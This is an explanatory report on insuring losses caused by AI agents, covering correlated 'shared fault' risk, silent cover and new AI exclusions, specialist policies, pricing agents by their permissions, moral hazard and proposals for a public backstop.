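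This is accumulation risk, an insurer's risk that one event triggers claims on many policies at once. It raises the price of insurance even when the average loss stays the same, because the insurer needs enough capital to survive a year when many policies claim together. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss, which is $19 million with independent claims and $1 billion with a shared fault. If investors want a 6% annual return on the capital needed beyond the average claims, the premium per policy rises from about $10,500 with independent claims to about $69,400 with a shared fault.

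A shared fault with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year is too rare for the EU rule's one-in-200-year test to capture, so an insurer could meet the rule and still fail if the fault occurred.

Agents built on the same or similar models make many of the same mistakes, so one fault could lead to claims on many policies. Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers account for over 80% of the market for foundation models. Claims could also rise on thousands of policies at once without any technical fault, for example if an appeal court made firms liable for everything their agents do.

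Insurers can protect themselves by capping what they pay for any one event. If the insurer in the example capped its total payments at $50 million, it would stay solvent, but each of the 1,000 firms would receive only $50,000 towards its $1 million loss and would bear the remaining 95% itself.

### Cover that nobody meant to sell

Most insurance for AI agents is unintentional and comes from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent" cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells policies for agents and benefits if older policies look inadequate. The figure is also hard to check because insurers collect little information about their customers' use of AI.

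Silent cover often leads to disputes. In the earlier example, a false invoice leads a company's agent to pay a thief. The cyber insurer may refuse to pay because nobody broke into the company's network. The crime insurer may argue that the company made the payment voluntarily, through its own authorised agent. A professional liability policy covers harm to clients, so it wouldn't pay for the company's own loss.

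Insurers have already disputed whether their policies cover losses from a major cyberattack. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya attack of 2017, and its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The two sides settled only in January 2024.

### New exclusions

Many insurers are now removing AI coverage from older policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 records of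 generative AI exclusions were in force by August.

The standard forms concern injury, property damage and harm from advertising, so they would not affect a claim for a misdirected payment. Broader exclusions matter more for finance. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone might remove cover. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI.

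John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest in insurers continuing to offer it. A firm with an explicit exclusion at least knows that it needs other protection, whereas a firm with silent cover, where the policy doesn't mention AI, may find out only after a loss whether it is covered.

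### Policies written for agents

A few specialists sell policies that expressly cover AI failures. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. By comparison, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. Chaucer and Armilla sell a combined product that sets out how to divide a loss between cyber, technology and AI cover, which could prevent a dispute like the one over the false invoice.

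Firms can't expect to recover much from the companies that supply the models. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a bank that pays OpenAI $2 million a year could recover at most $2 million of a $100 million loss. OpenAI is reportedly insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks.

### How insurers could offer billions by 2030

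Trout and colleagues argue that large firms could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Their framework has eight parts:

- shared data on incidents
- models of catastrophes
- safety standards
- clear contracts
- assessment of customers
- pricing
- monitoring during the policy
- claims handling that includes finding the cause

An insurer that excludes faults in a supplier's model from coverage has to prove that the fault began in that model. To do so, it needs the customer's logs, so a safety standard has to require the customer to keep them.

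Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but agents change too quickly for past claims to be a reliable guide. By some estimates, the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. One proposed response is for insurers to rely more on repeated tests, including simulated attacks and tests that deliberately cause a fault in one agent to see whether other agents contain the damage.

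Nuclear insurers, like insurers of AI agents, had little history to use. They estimated one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. A later study found the insurers' figure to be of the right order of magnitude. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since a reactor changes far less in a year than an agent does.

AIUC's own analysis suggests that each year from 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled while use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. AIUC considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. It also believes the largest losses are growing, which would make agents harder to insure even if accidents became rarer.

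The 2030 date is better read as a target than a forecast. Even a $1 billion limit would be twenty times today's highest, and each insurer has a reason to keep its claims data from competitors. Insurers have sold cyber policies since the late 1990s, yet these cover only about 1% of the world's cyber losses, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026). The three work for the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, neither of which sells insurance.

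Even a policy worth billions might not cover a fault shared by many agents. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the agents' underlying model for now, because insurers can't yet manage that risk.

### Pricing an agent by what it can do

In *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026), Zhu, an engineer at New York University, proposes five layers of evidence for assessing a customer. For an agent that pays suppliers, the insurer would first record what the agent can do, such as how much money it can send without approval. It would then check the controls, list the ways the agent could cause a loss, and estimate the cost of each from similar cyber or professional liability claims. Finally, it would map which other customers depend on the same model, cloud company or software.

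The premium would depend more on the agent's permissions than on the company's revenue. An agent that drafts payments for a person to approve would cost less to insure than one that sends them itself, even if both used the same model. Pricing by permissions would reward firms for setting hard limits and approval rules. Ordinary security checks may not be enough. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to provide insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

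Insurance can also make a firm less careful because the insurer pays for part of its losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Zhu's sample clauses are meant to limit this by covering only listed agents and tools, and by requiring the firm to keep logs and approval records and report any major increase in an agent's autonomy. A separate limit for AI losses would stop them from using up the firm's cyber cover.

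Zhu differs from Trout and colleagues on the shared fault. One of Zhu's clauses would cover the failure of a named outside model, after a waiting period and up to a lower limit. Customers would get some protection, but the insurer would have to add up its exposure to each model. Zhu does not estimate the most important number, the probability of such a failure, so insurers would still have to guess it.

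### More claims, or a different kind of risk?

Insurers disagree about whether AI requires a new approach. Munich Re expects that AI agents will at first change how often attacks happen more than how much damage each one does (Wells, 2026, *Agentic AI poised to shape both offensive and defensive cyber measures*). CyberCube says that insurers generally treat AI as a multiplier of existing risks, but that dependence on a few suppliers also makes losses more likely to occur together (Insurance Times, 2026). CyberCube's *H1 2026 Global Threat Briefing* (2026) traces these dependencies from chip makers through cloud companies to foundation models.

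The earlier example of 1,000 policies shows how much depends on the answer.

| Case | Average yearly claims | One-in-200-year claims |
|---|---|---|
| Independent claims, 1% chance each | $10 million | $19 million |
| Independent claims, 2% chance each | $20 million | $32 million |
| One shared fault, 1% chance | $10 million | $1 billion |

An insurer can stay in business by roughly doubling its premiums if AI only doubles the number of claims, but higher premiums alone won't keep it solvent if AI makes many claims likely to occur at the same time.

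Munich Re, which sells reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against cyber losses, benefits if the risk looks manageable, while CyberCube, which sells models of cyber risk, benefits if insurers think their existing models are inadequate. The record so far fits Munich Re's view somewhat better, because as of July 2026 Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss from an attack on a weakness that agents share. However, Currat and colleagues mention an AI-assisted attack that spread through a supply chain to several major organisations, including the European Commission. Such a short record can't rule out a rare shared failure, and the CrowdStrike outage showed how one supplier's error can disrupt thousands of firms. Currat and colleagues consider correlated losses the main challenge for cyber insurance, and warn that systemic events could threaten insurers' solvency. If an insurer failed, the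 harm could spread to firms it covers that don't use AI agents.

### A public backstop

Private insurers have refused to cover some very large shared losses without government support. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many stopped covering terrorism. Banks often require borrowers to be insured, so major construction projects stalled. In 2002 Congress created a government backstop for terrorism insurance. For a certified attack, the government now pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible.

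Papers by CSIS and by Trout and colleagues both suggest a public backstop for extreme AI losses. Both papers have ties to organisations with an interest in their recommendations. The CSIS paper also recommends licensing organisations to verify AI systems, an approach that its sponsor, Fathom, promotes. Several of Trout's co-authors work for insurers and brokers, which could sell more policies if taxpayers covered the worst losses.

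The main objection to the government covering part of the losses is moral hazard. Suppose insurers could spend $2 million a year on checks that halve a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion shared loss. The checks would save $5 million a year on average. But if the government paid 80% of the loss, the insurers would save only $1 million, less than the checks cost. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism scheme has had this kind of effect. The problem could be worse with AI, because firms choose their agents' models and permissions but have little influence over terrorists.

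Both groups therefore prefer the US system for nuclear accidents. A power company's own insurance pays roughly the first $500 million, the industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government steps in only after that. Under such a system, the industry would bear the whole $1 billion loss in the example, so it would gain from the checks. The incentive would still weaken for losses far above the industry's share.

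Governments may rescue important firms in a disaster even without a formal backstop, so refusing to create one doesn't remove moral hazard. An explicit scheme could at least charge fees and require safety measures in return. But CSIS goes too far in arguing that a backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out, because the promise alone could make firms less careful. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs special treatment. They argue that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies and that a dedicated AI insurance market will develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

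The law would also have to define the event that triggers payment. Nuclear reactors are at known sites, but a faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of firms, and investigators might need months to connect them. CSIS wants Congress to specify the type of failure, the minimum total loss and who certifies it, to avoid another dispute like Merck's.

Even if the law were clear, insurance would pay too slowly to stop a payment crisis. A firm that suddenly owed billions, as ICBC's US brokerage did in 2023, would still need money from a parent company or a central bank before the insurer paid.
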